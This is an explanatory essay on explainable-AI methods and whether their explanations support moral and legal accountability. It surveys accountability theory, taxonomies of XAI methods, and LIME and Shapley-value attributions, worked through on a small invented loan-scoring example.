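# Explainable AI methods, how they are classified, and whether explanations can support moral and legal accountability

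## What is explained, and what it means to be accountable

Explainable AI (XAI) methods are meant to show people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output, or how the model works in general. Interest in them has grown because organisations now use such models to help decide who gets bail, a job interview, a place in a health programme or a loan. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača et al., 2022) gives the field's usual aims as legal compliance, trust and accountability. Accountability is the least straightforward of these because it requires people to hold someone to account, and it is not obvious that giving them information in the form of an explanation achieves that.

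### Models, features and thresholds

Developers of a machine-learning model choose the general form of its calculation but leave some of the numbers in it, called weights, to be set by training. They run the model on past cases with known results, such as ten years of loans and whether the borrowers repaid, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to those results. The trained model is the calculation with the resulting weights. Each input to the model, such as an applicant's income, is called a feature. The output is often a score, and someone must set a decision threshold, the cut-off at which the answer becomes yes, to turn that score into a decision.

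People can read some models but not others. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), a paper on who is responsible for what learning machines do, contrasts older expert systems with neural networks. An expert system stores its knowledge as explicit rules that a programmer can inspect and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of weights, and people can find out what that is only indirectly, by running test cases and observing the outputs. A model is a black box when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because it is complex or because it is kept secret. If a lender keeps even a simple formula secret, applicants cannot follow how it produces a decision.

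The running example is an invented loan model small enough to fit in a table and check by hand. Its two features are income (low or high) and credit record (clean or showing a default, meaning a failure to repay a debt).

| Income | Credit record | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Default | 0 | Refuse |
| Low | Clean | 10 | Refuse |
| High | Default | 30 | Refuse |
| High | Clean | 60 | Lend |

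The bank lends to anyone who scores 50 or more. Applicant A has a low income and has defaulted, and scores 0. Applicant B has a high income and never defaulted, but someone entered a default in B's record by mistake, so B scores 30. The bank refuses both. With a correct record, B would have scored 60 and got the loan.

A clean record adds 10 points for a low earner and 30 for a high earner, so the effect of a default depends on income. This will be a problem later for methods that give each feature one number. The bank also chose the threshold of 50. If it had chosen 30, B would have received the loan despite the false record. Inspecting the weights could not show why the bank chose 50. Real credit models have far too many inputs to print as a table, so to stay realistic, this example assumes that neither the applicants nor the loan officer who signs the letters has ever seen the model.

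### Three things called an explanation

B asks the bank why it refused. One good answer gives the cause, which is that B's high income and recorded default produced a score of 30, below the threshold of 50. That answer would be just as accurate if the bank's policy were outrageous.

*The Case Against Explainability* (2023), a paper on reason-giving in law, treats an explanation as picking out the main factors behind a decision, while a justification must also show that the decision was right and just. A bank that refuses a loan to someone who has defaulted before might justify the refusal by arguing that such people are more likely to default again and that it is entitled to decline the risk. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), the philosopher Angela Smith points out that "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for causes, because it makes no sense to demand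 that people justify their height.

B's case shows that a causal explanation can be exactly correct while the justification fails, here because its factual premise is false of B. The premise is true of A, so the remaining question in A's case is whether the policy is fair.

The third sense of "explanation" is an account that someone gives to a person entitled to ask for it. Suppose an engineer works out exactly why B scored 30, adds a paragraph defending the policy, and files the note without showing it to B. The note contains both a cause and a justification, but nobody has explained anything to B. The three senses overlap in everyday speech. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) draws on research in which people explain things to each other in conversation and support their claims with argument as they go, so that explaining blends into justifying. A computational method, by contrast,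 produces at best a correct statement of the cause, and a person still has to supply the justification and answer to the applicant. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, accordingly treats the technical part as a means of supporting the answers that human users and developers give to the people their decisions affect.

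### Accountability as a relation

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, follows earlier scholarship in tracing the idea to 1085, when William I of England required property holders to give a count of what they owned. Now citizens call their rulers to account instead. The word has also become a loose term of praise for good government, so Bovens set out to define it precisely enough to check whether a given official or agency was accountable.

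On this definition, accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor may be a person or an organisation, and the forum may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The relation counts as accountability when the actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Normally the actor first informs the forum, then the forum questions whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate, and then it judges. Bovens speaks of "consequences" instead of "sanctions" because many ombudsmen have no power to punish and still get people redress. The consequences need not follow, but they must be possible; otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

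In the loan example, the actor is the bank, which deployed the model. The forum might be a regulator, a court or an ombudsman, or B, if B can question the bank and its answers can have consequences. If the bank published the score table on its website, that would be transparency. Bovens regards transparency as an important aid to accountability but not sufficient for it, because information can be open to everyone without any particular forum scrutinising it. An automatic letter to B listing "main reasons for refusal" is a little better because it is addressed to someone, but it contains only part of an explanation and gives B nobody to question.

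*Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) compares Bovens's definition with that of the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, who ties the sanction to a failure to inform or justify and treats punishment for the decision itself as separate. Under Lindberg's definition, if a bank gave a full account of a bad decision, any consequences would come under some other rule. Writing on algorithms has mostly adopted Bovens's definition, and papers such as *Follow the Norm* (2026) and *LAAF* (2026) still start from it. *LAAF* also states that accountability is not a synonym for explainability, transparency or responsibility.

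There is some disagreement about who can be the actor. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies a similar definition to AI systems themselves and finds that too often people can neither question nor sanction them. It is hard to see what consequence a table of four scores could face. *Follow the Norm* counts the habit of treating AI systems as moral agents among the obstacles to accountability. It also includes the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of finding who is answerable when many people contributed to an outcome. Even the small loan example involves whoever kept the credit record, whoever trained the model, whoever chose the threshold, and the officer who signed.

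### Moral responsibility and legal liability

A person or organization can be accountable in Bovens's sense without having done anything wrong, as a bank is when it passes its annual audit. Moral responsibility concerns whether a person stands in the right relation to an action to deserve praise or blame for it. Causing harm is not enough to deserve blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. It may be wrong to blame them even though they caused the explosion.

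Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that moral responsibility comes in three forms. An action is attributable to someone when it expresses their character, which makes admiration or disdain fitting. Someone is answerable when others can assess the reasons they acted on. Talbert (2016), reviewing Shoemaker's later book *Responsibility from the Margins*, explains that we ask an answerable person why they did this instead of that, which presupposes that they could see the reasons for the alternative. Accountability, in Shoemaker's sense, concerns a person's regard for others. Those who flout the demands that define a relationship expose themselves to anger and sanctions.

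Shoemaker illustrates answerability and accountability with a married couple, George and Martha. In one story, George ignores every hint and gives Martha her least favourite flowers each anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, she discovers his affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker takes George to be answerable in the first story and accountable in the second. Smith, replying to Shoemaker, thinks answerability is the only kind of responsibility involved and that the two offences differ only in seriousness. If Martha lost her temper over the flowers, Smith argues, nothing about George or his conduct would have changed, so her reaction cannot decide which kind of responsibility he bears. That is a good objection to the example, though perhaps not to the whole theory. The dispute matters less than it might for the loan case, since both philosophers accept answerability,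 the idea that others may rightly ask for the reasons behind some conduct.

The loan officer can be asked why they refused B instead of checking the record first. If they can only reply that the score was 30, they have stated a cause but offered no reason of their own. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes two better replies. Someone offering a justification denies that their conduct was faulty, while someone offering an excuse admits the fault but denies that they deserve blame for it. The officer cannot justify refusing a sound applicant on the basis of a false entry, but may well have an excuse if nothing in the file looked wrong and checking every entry was not part of the job.

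Shoemaker uses "accountability" to describe which reactions a person's conduct makes fitting, while Bovens uses it for a relation between parties, which can include organisations. From here on, "accountability" without a qualifier means Bovens's relation.

Legal liability differs from moral responsibility. Smith allows that legal punishment may have conditions beyond those of moral responsibility. Conversely, the law can make a firm pay for harm when nobody at the firm was at fault. Where the law assigns no liability, people can still ask who was morally responsible, as Matthias remarks of one case under German law. Legal duties to explain a decision also depend on particular statutes, so a lender may owe B a legal explanation that philosophers would find inadequate, or a moral one that no court would enforce.

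### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Philosophers usually set two conditions on moral responsibility, and both go back to Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), the person must have had adequate control over the action and must have been suitably aware of what they were doing. The knowledge condition covers awareness of the action itself, its moral significance and its consequences, and on some views also the alternatives.

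In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button in a gym, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John's ignorance would normally excuse him, but it may not if it is his own fault, for instance because he threw away the operating booklet unread. A bank that buys a scoring model and never asks how it works may likewise be at fault for its ignorance. Coeckelbergh notes that Aristotle's list of the things a person can be ignorant of includes the instrument, which most modern accounts leave out. In that sense, a banker who cannot explain why an AI system recommends refusing credit does not know what they are doing.

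Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines undermine both conditions. His argument starts with ordinary machines, where the manufacturer specifies what a device will do, usually in a manual, and so gives the operator control over it. An operator who uses the device as specified is responsible for the results, but the manufacturer is responsible if the device departs from the specification. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is to blame.

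A machine that learns in use no longer has a fixed specification. Matthias imagines an adaptive elevator that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at considerable financial cost. No command from the operator caused the wait. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had altered its own parameters to suit the building's traffic, so nobody could have predicted or prevented this failure. Knowing that 97 per cent of elevators run close to their optimum does not tell anyone what this one will do. The failure is also not a defect in the usual sense, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Human supervision is often impossible or too expensive, and society will not give such machines up. If people may be held responsible only for what they could control and foresee, then nobody can be held responsible for a growing class of harms. Matthias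 named this the responsibility gap. Many works dispute it, including *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, which argues that autonomous systems need not produce such a gap.

The loan model fits the argument only in part. Its weights stopped changing when training ended, so the same inputs will give the same score tomorrow, and the bank could tabulate every score. The harm to B began with a false entry, a clerical error that can presumably be traced to whoever made it. Matthias's worry about knowledge still applies. If nobody at the bank can tell why the model gives the scores it does, its staff are using an instrument they do not understand, however consistently it behaves. Explanation methods are meant to fix that, but they do less to give staff control. If an officer learns why B scored 30 only after the letter has gone out, the explanation adds to what the officer knows but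 did not affect the decision.

What counts as a repair depends on who is asking. B needs to learn that the record shows a default, and then needs someone with the power to correct it. A regulator who suspects that the bank treats low earners unfairly needs to know how the model behaves across all applicants, which B's file will not show. A colleague wondering whether to blame the officer needs to know what the officer knew and could have checked, which no analysis of the model will show. Which kind of explanation does each form of accountability require, and which of these explanations can a method that works on the model alone provide?

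## How surveys define and classify explanation methods

Surveys of explanation methods collect published methods and sort them. Most propose a taxonomy, a set of classes with criteria for assigning methods to them. Surveys are good evidence of what researchers have built and which differences between methods they think matter, but not of whether the methods work. A method that explains individual predictions is correctly classified as "local" even if its explanations are false.

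### What "interpretable" and "explainable" mean

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized researchers for calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. His reading of the literature suggested that the term was ill-defined, rather than that researchers shared a definition nobody had written down. The paper is a critical essay, not a systematic review, but many later surveys build on its main distinction between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanations, which give further information about a trained model, often without revealing how it works.

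Lipton describes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model and work through every calculation in a reasonable time, as with the four-row loan table. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A credit model with 300 clearly labelled inputs might be decomposable even though nobody could hold all of it in mind. The third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

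A very large decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network, so Lipton rejects the common assumption that linear models and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in an answer, so a person may be able to trace one applicant's path through a tree that is too big to understand as a whole. The weights in a linear model can also mislead people. The association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, so someone who saw only the weight for vaccination could draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

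Human decision-makers have none of these forms of transparency. They can offer post-hoc explanations, but the way they reach a decision may differ from the way they explain it. Lipton cites reports that admissions decisions credited to "leadership" or "originality" often hid racial or gender discrimination. Lipton also warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may produce plausible but misleading ones.

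*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or show something to people in terms they can understand. This definition covers both simple models and post-hoc explanations. The paper's more distinctive contribution is to explain when people need interpretability. They don't need it for a machine that sorts letters by postal code, because its errors do little harm or because long use has shown that it works. They need it when developers cannot fully state what they want. For example, a bank can train a model to minimise defaults, but it cannot write down everything it means by fairness, so someone has to examine how the model decides.

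Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to test claims of interpretability, which they say too often rest on "you'll know it when you see it". The most demanding test gives the explanation to real users doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. A less demanding test gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation. The least demanding test involves no people and measures a proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree. They recommend this last test mainly when experiments with people have already supported the interpretability of that type of model.

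Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed about 400 contributions and distinguished interpretability from explainability. They treat interpretability as a passive property, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as an active one, covering whatever a model or procedure does to clarify how the model works. They call an AI system explainable to a given audience if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. The same system can therefore be explainable to an engineer but not to applicant B. They accept this consequence, and note that even a linear model may need a post-hoc explanation when the reader is not an expert.

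Making the audience part of the definition is an improvement, but the final definition keeps comprehension and doesn't mention accuracy. In their glossary, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include both, associating explainability with an accurate stand-in for the decision-maker that people can also comprehend. A letter giving B a simple but false reason for the refusal could seem clear to B.

The vocabulary has not settled since. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three levels and describes interpretability as ill-defined. It also uses "algorithmic transparency" for models whose mathematical steps from input to output can be examined, whereas Lipton meant the training procedure. The change matters because Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the levels as nested, so that every simulatable model is also algorithmically transparent. That is wrong under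 Lipton's definition, because anyone can simulate the loan table even if nobody understands the training procedure that produced its four scores.

From here on, an "interpretable model" is one simple enough for a person to follow its computation directly, and a "post-hoc explanation" comes from a separate procedure applied after training. "Explanation method" covers both approaches.

### How the surveys gathered their material

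In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) reviewed existing surveys. They searched Google Scholar for combinations of terms, checked the titles of the first 300 results for each search, read the promising abstracts and followed up references. They found more than 70 surveys published between 2010 and early 2021, and describe more than 50 of them. They merged the terms from these surveys into one taxonomy that follows the steps of building an explanation system: defining the problem, choosing the component that produces the explanations, and measuring its quality. They illustrate the taxonomy with more than 50 methods.

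Vilone and Longo (2021), in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, examined the methods directly. Their searches returned several thousand results, but only the first ten pages contained relevant ones. They collected about 170 peer-reviewed publications from those pages and found about 50 more through the publications' bibliographies.

Both reviews depend on how Google Scholar ranks its results, and Schwalbe and Finzel also used citation counts to choose which surveys to describe, so well-known work had an advantage. Vilone and Longo's exclusions matter more for accountability. They left out studies that applied an existing method to a specific problem, partly to keep the number of articles manageable. This is reasonable in a catalogue of new methods, but it removes many studies in which a doctor or loan officer might have used an explanation.

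### The common axes

The surveys differ, but they share several ways of classifying methods. One is by the stage at which the explanation arises. It may be built in, as when the bank uses a model that people can read, or added afterwards (post-hoc). Schwalbe and Finzel add intermediate cases, including "self-explaining" models that output an explanation with each prediction.

Methods are also classified by how much access to the model they need. A model-agnostic method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so an analyst can apply it to any kind of model. A model-specific method uses the internals, such as the weights of a neural network, or works only for certain designs. Schwalbe and Finzel also describe hybrids that need some intermediate results but not the full design. If the bank lets an auditor submit test applicants but keeps the weights secret, the auditor can use only model-agnostic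 methods.

Scope separates local explanations, which concern one output, from global ones, which describe the model's behaviour as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim give a rejected loan application as an example of a local question. They suggest that local explanations suit someone who needs a justification for a specific decision, while global ones suit someone looking for bias. The loan example supports using global explanations to look for bias, because a global description would reveal that a default counts against high earners more than low earners, while an explanation of A's score alone would not. However, a local explanation gives the cause of a decision, not a justification for it.

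The remaining axis is the form of the output. Vilone and Longo present this as their main addition and distinguish numerical, rule-based, textual, visual and mixed explanations. They argue that different users need different formats. Developers want an accurate account of the model's logic, which rules can state compactly, while lay people prefer a story about which inputs mattered most. The categories overlap, and Vilone and Longo illustrate numerical explanations with bar charts, which are also visual. Schwalbe and Finzel handle this better by separating the kind of information from its presentation. In their scheme, the contribution of B's recorded default to B's score is the same information whether the bank prints a number, draws a bar or writes a sentence.

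Five well-known methods illustrate the axes. LIME uses a simple linear model to approximate a complex model near one case. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide an output among the features. Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a neural network's choice of label. A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ to change the output, such as "with a clean record, you would have got the loan". A decision tree is both the model and the explanation.

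| Method | Stage | Access | Scope | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Built in | Model-specific | Global; a single path is local | Rules |
| LIME | Post-hoc | Model-agnostic | Local | Feature attributions from a simple linear model |
| SHAP | Post-hoc | Model-agnostic, with some model-specific versions | Usually local | Feature attributions |
| Grad-CAM | Post-hoc | Model-specific | Local | Heat map over an image |
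| Counterfactual explanation | Post-hoc | Either, depending on the version | Local | A changed input that gets a different output |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. Schwalbe and Finzel class SHAP as local, while Vilone and Longo list it as global but TreeExplainer, a version of SHAP for tree-based models, as local. "Local" is the better label for the basic method, which scores the features of one case at a time, although analysts can combine the scores from many cases into a global summary. A decision tree can also serve as a post-hoc explanation if an analyst trains it to imitate an already trained neural network.

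### Disagreements between taxonomies

*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compares eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contain or discuss such taxonomies. Speith chose the papers as representative and does not claim to have searched systematically, so the review can show that inconsistencies exist but not how common they are.

Speith found that the papers sort methods in four ways. Some classify them by functioning, meaning how a method extracts information from a model, for instance by altering the inputs slightly and watching the output. Speith recommends this for people who want to develop new methods. Others classify them by result, such as feature importance, representative examples or a surrogate model (a simpler model that imitates the original), which helps people choose a method for an application. Conceptual taxonomies use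 separate axes like those in the table. They give a good overview and are easy to extend, though this may lead to too many dimensions, as Sokol and Flach propose more than 30. Mixed taxonomies, including that of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, start with stage and access and then list four categories side by side: simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation.

Speith's criticism of mixed taxonomies is convincing. Readers will expect categories on the same level to exclude each other, but these overlap. LIME fits all four categories because it builds a simplified model, scores features, can display the result as a picture and concerns a single case. Some mixed taxonomies also leave no place for local or visual explanations among model-specific methods, although heat maps made from a network's internals are often both local and visual. The other approaches also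 have weaknesses. Sorting only by functioning or only by result leaves out half of what a reader needs to know, and the conceptual axes are so technical that a psychologist may find little use for them.

Speith also compared how different papers label the same method. Some labels differ without conflicting. LIME appears as a "surrogate model" in one paper and as "explanation by simplification" in another, which are two names for the same thing. Counterfactual explanations appear under "local" in one paper and "example-based" in another, and both labels can be correct because the first describes scope and the second describes the result. Two taxonomies conflict more seriously over DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, which are methods for scoring the inputs of neural networks. One places DeepLIFT among methods that perturb the input and Integrated Gradients among those that do not, and the other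 does the reverse.

To remedy this, Speith proposes a combined taxonomy, a searchable database of classified methods, and a decision tree to help people choose a suitable method. The combined taxonomy keeps stage, access and scope, adds functioning, result and output format as separate dimensions, and lets a method have several labels in one dimension. This solves the problem with LIME, but people may still disagree on the labels. For example, Speith classifies counterfactual explanations as "feature relevance", while the earlier papers had classified them in two other ways.

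Speith also suggests a dimension for fidelity, called faithfulness here, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. This would be a valuable addition, but it can't be assigned just from knowing how a method works. That knowledge is enough to classify LIME as post-hoc, but someone has to test LIME's explanation of B's refusal on the bank's model to find out whether it is faithful.

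### Newer surveys and language models

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) still uses the basic axes, classifying methods by stage, type (model-specific or model-agnostic) and scope. It covers more than 100 studies of AI systems that analyse images of tissue samples, and reports that most methods in the field are post-hoc, model-specific and local. It calls the axes independent, which is slightly too strong because, as Vilone and Longo point out, an explanation built into a model's design is automatically specific to that model.

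Innani and colleagues also add a level to the scope axis for explanations of a tissue region or a complete slide, between those of one small patch and those of a whole population of patients. Sokol and Flach had earlier proposed a similar middle level, the cohort. A regulator asking how the bank treats low earners would want an explanation at this level, since the question concerns one group of applicants.

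Language models are harder to classify this way. Innani and colleagues list written rationales from language models among the possible outputs of pathology systems. Suppose the bank had a language model read B's file, decide, and write a letter giving its reasons. The letter resembles the output of a self-explaining model, so its reasons might count as built in. If the officer asked for the reasons only after the decision, they would look post-hoc, even though the same model produced them without a separate procedure. Neither label indicates whether the reasons describe the computation that led to the refusal.

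The other axes are also hard to apply. Asking the model for its reasons seems model-agnostic because it requires no access to the model's internals, but it works only on models that can write. Scope is unclear too. A language model produces text piece by piece, so the "one output" that a local explanation concerns could be a word, the whole letter or the decision to refuse. Even within pathology, Innani and colleagues have difficulty classifying attention weights, which are numbers that a model computes during normal operation to set how much each part of the input counts. They give these weights as an example of a built-in explanation but group them, for convenience, with methods that analysts usually apply after training.

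### Whether the axes record what accountability needs

In an accountability relation, the recipient of an explanation may be in conflict with the organisation providing it and needs to be able to use it. The common axes for classifying explanation methods cover little of this.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues come closest to recording who an explanation is for. They list nine goals of explainability and match each to an audience, assigning fairness and privacy to regulators and to the people whom decisions affect. Their count of the literature up to 2019 includes more than a hundred works under "informativeness", 14 under fairness and one under privacy. Accountability is not among the nine goals, because they treat it as a separate principle that responsible organisations should adopt alongside explainability. However, they classify the methods by technique and not by audience. Schwalbe and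 Finzel explicitly leave the recipient's background out of their taxonomy.

The scope of an explanation does not identify who receives it either. Speith reports a proposal by Langer and colleagues that people affected by decisions will mostly want local explanations and regulators global ones. This is a sensible rule of thumb about what each group wants to know, but an engineer debugging B's case needs a local explanation as much as B does, and the bank could give one to the engineer and nothing to B.

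None of the common axes for classifying methods covers conflicts of interest. B wants the loan, while the bank may want to protect its model and avoid complaints. When the surveys discuss opposed interests, they often treat the person receiving the explanation as the threat. Schwalbe and Finzel mention limits on how many queries an explanation method may send to a model, so that users cannot search systematically for inputs that get the output they want. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve a credit score by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming more able to repay. These are real problems for lenders. Lipton's warning about misleading explanations covers the opposite danger, that a provider will choose explanations that placate people, but no one classifies methods by this risk.

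The access axis helps a little here. Innani and colleagues point out that methods that alter the input work even on a vendor's black-box model. An outside auditor could therefore produce an explanation without relying on the bank's account of its model, if the bank or a court let the auditor submit test cases. B would normally not be able to submit them.

Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy includes interactivity, meaning whether a user can only inspect an explanation or can also send corrections back. In their examples, users correct labels in the data, change the weight of a feature or amend a generated explanation. These options would suit the bank's engineers, who could use them to improve the system. But B's complaint is about a false entry in a file, and the model may need no improvement.

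In 2016, Lipton discussed proposed European rules that would let people contest algorithmic decisions, and set out two conditions that B's case would have to meet. The explanation must make claims that someone could show to be false, and there must be a way to challenge those claims and change the decision if they are false. "Your record shows a default" meets the first condition. Whether B's case meets the second depends on the bank's complaints procedure. Lipton added that published work on interpretability had hardly addressed contestability. Innani and colleagues define contestability separately from their three axes, and assess it by checking whether the clinic's workflow includes usable means of inspection, override and audit. A hospital or bank has to provide these, whichever explanation method it uses.

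The bank could send the explanation "with a clean record, you would have got the loan" to an engineer, to B with the address of someone who can reopen the case, or to B with no right of appeal. Its entries in the table would be the same in all three cases. Telling the cases apart would require studying what people manage to do with the explanation, which is closer to Doshi-Velez and Kim's most demanding kind of test than to any taxonomy of methods. One of their proposals was a shared collection of loan-discrimination cases in which a system's outputs have to help a lawyer reach a decision.

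## Methods that score the inputs: LIME, Shapley values and gradients

A feature attribution is a number that represents how much one input contributed to one output. For applicant A, whose low income and default led to a score of 0, the attributions could be −40 for income and −20 for the default. In its letter to A, a bank could list the inputs with the most negative attributions as the "main reasons for refusal". LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produce attributions, or a heat map for images. But they calculate different things, and whoever runs them makes choices that can change which input looks most important.

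### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The method is based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still be roughly linear in a small region, just as a short piece of a curve is nearly straight.

To explain one applicant's score, an analyst makes many altered copies of the application, runs them all through the model and records the scores. Copies closer to the original get more weight. The analyst then fits a small linear model to the weighted results and uses its weights as the explanation. With text, the altered copies lack some of the words, and with images, some patches are grey. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

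$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $x$ is the case to explain, $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is a simplified description of the copy, such as a list of which words remain. $f(z)$ is the complex model's output, and $g(z')$ is the simple model's approximation of it. $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight $\pi_x(z)$ falls as that distance grows. $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, for example by limiting how many features $g$ may use.

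The loan model has only four possible applicants, so an analyst can fit $g$ without sampling. If $\sigma$ is so large that all four count equally, the best linear model starts at −5 and adds 40 for a high income and 20 for a clean record, which is wrong by 5 points for every applicant. If $\sigma$ is very small, the applicant who differs from A in both respects hardly counts, and the best fit starts at 0 and adds 30 for a high income and 10 for a clean record. This is right for A and for the two applicants who differ from A in one respect, but it gives the fourth applicant 40 points instead of 60. The importance of A's default is therefore 20 points or 10, depending on a setting that A will not see.

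LIME is model-agnostic, so it can be run using only test queries to the model. Its running time depends mainly on how long the model takes to return a prediction. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies to explain a prediction by a model made of 1,000 decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a large neural network's prediction for one image took about ten minutes. Besides $\sigma$, the analyst chooses how to alter the copies, how to measure distance and how many features to report.

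The sampling is random, so two runs can produce different explanations of the same decision. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to make LIME fairly robust to this randomness. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the uncertainty is too large to ignore, and *TRACE* (2026), a paper on governing explanations in working systems, considers it inherent in the method. A bank could reuse the same random numbers so that A always gets the same letter, but that would only hide the variation.

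LIME can still be useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94 per cent accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME picked out words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The developers could check LIME's explanation against the data instead of relying on it alone, but an applicant usually has no such data.

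### Shapley values and the choice of reference case

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a shared cost among the people who incurred it. To apply it to a model, analysts treat the features as the people and the score as the cost. They also need a reference case, often called a baseline, which is another real or invented applicant to compare with A.

The calculation starts with the reference applicant and changes one feature at a time to A's value, noting how much the score moves at each step. The effect of a step can depend on which changes came before, so the method averages over every possible order. The formula for feature $i$ is

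$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$. The number of features in the group is $|S|$. $v(S)$ is the model's score when the features in $S$ have A's values and the rest have the reference applicant's. The bracket is therefore the effect of switching feature $i$ to A's value after switching the group $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. (The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.)

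The reference is an applicant with a high income and a clean record, who scores 60. Income and record can be added in only two orders, each with a weight of one half.

| Order of the changes | Effect of income | Effect of the default |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 to 10: −50 | 10 to 0: −10 |
| Default first | 30 to 0: −30 | 60 to 30: −30 |
| Average | −40 | −20 |

The two averages add up to −60, the full difference between A's score and the reference applicant's. Income appears to account for twice as much of that difference as the default.

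Now compare A with an applicant who also has a low income but has a clean record, and who scores 10. Their incomes are the same, so income gets 0 and the default gets −10. The default is now the only factor to blame, although neither the model nor A has changed. The same calculation for all four possible reference cases, including those for applicant B, the high earner with the false default, gives these results:

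| Reference applicant (score) | A: income | A: default | B: income | B: default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, clean record (60) | −40 | −20 | 0 | −30 |
| Low income, clean record (10) | 0 | −10 | +40 | −20 |
| High income, default (30) | −30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low income, default (0) | 0 | 0 | +30 | 0 |

Every row is correct because each compares the applicant with a different person. The first row shows why the applicant scored lower than someone with the best possible file, and the second compares them with a low earner who has always repaid. The choice of reference applicant matters even more for B. If that person has also defaulted, B's false entry gets a score of 0 and would drop out of any list of main reasons, even though it is the whole cause of the refusal.

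*The Explanation Game* (2019) concludes that the person receiving the explanation should consciously choose the reference cases, because each choice amounts to a different question of the form "why this outcome instead of that one?" That would suit B, who could ask to be compared with people who got loans. But the bank normally runs the software, and B may not know that the reference cases were a choice.

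The bank also chooses which output to explain. Suppose it codes a loan as 1 and a refusal as 0, and compares A with the high earner who has a clean record. A's lower income or A's default would be enough on its own to cause a refusal. Whichever is introduced first gets the full −1, so each averages −½. The two inputs therefore contribute equally to A's refusal, although their contributions to A's score are in a ratio of two to one.

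The figure of −20 for the default is the average of the 10 points that a low earner loses and the 30 that a high earner loses, so it also doesn't match what anyone actually loses. One number per feature cannot express an effect that depends on another feature, however carefully the analyst chooses the reference case.

### Completeness, linearity and uniqueness

The usual argument for Shapley values is that they are the only scores that satisfy certain reasonable requirements, called axioms. One of these axioms is completeness, which requires the scores for all features to add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for the reference. If there are many reference cases, their average output is used instead. A's scores of −40 and −20 meet this requirement because they add up to −60. LIME's scores don't have to meet it, and the broad version of LIME above gives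 A a score of −5 when the true score is 0.

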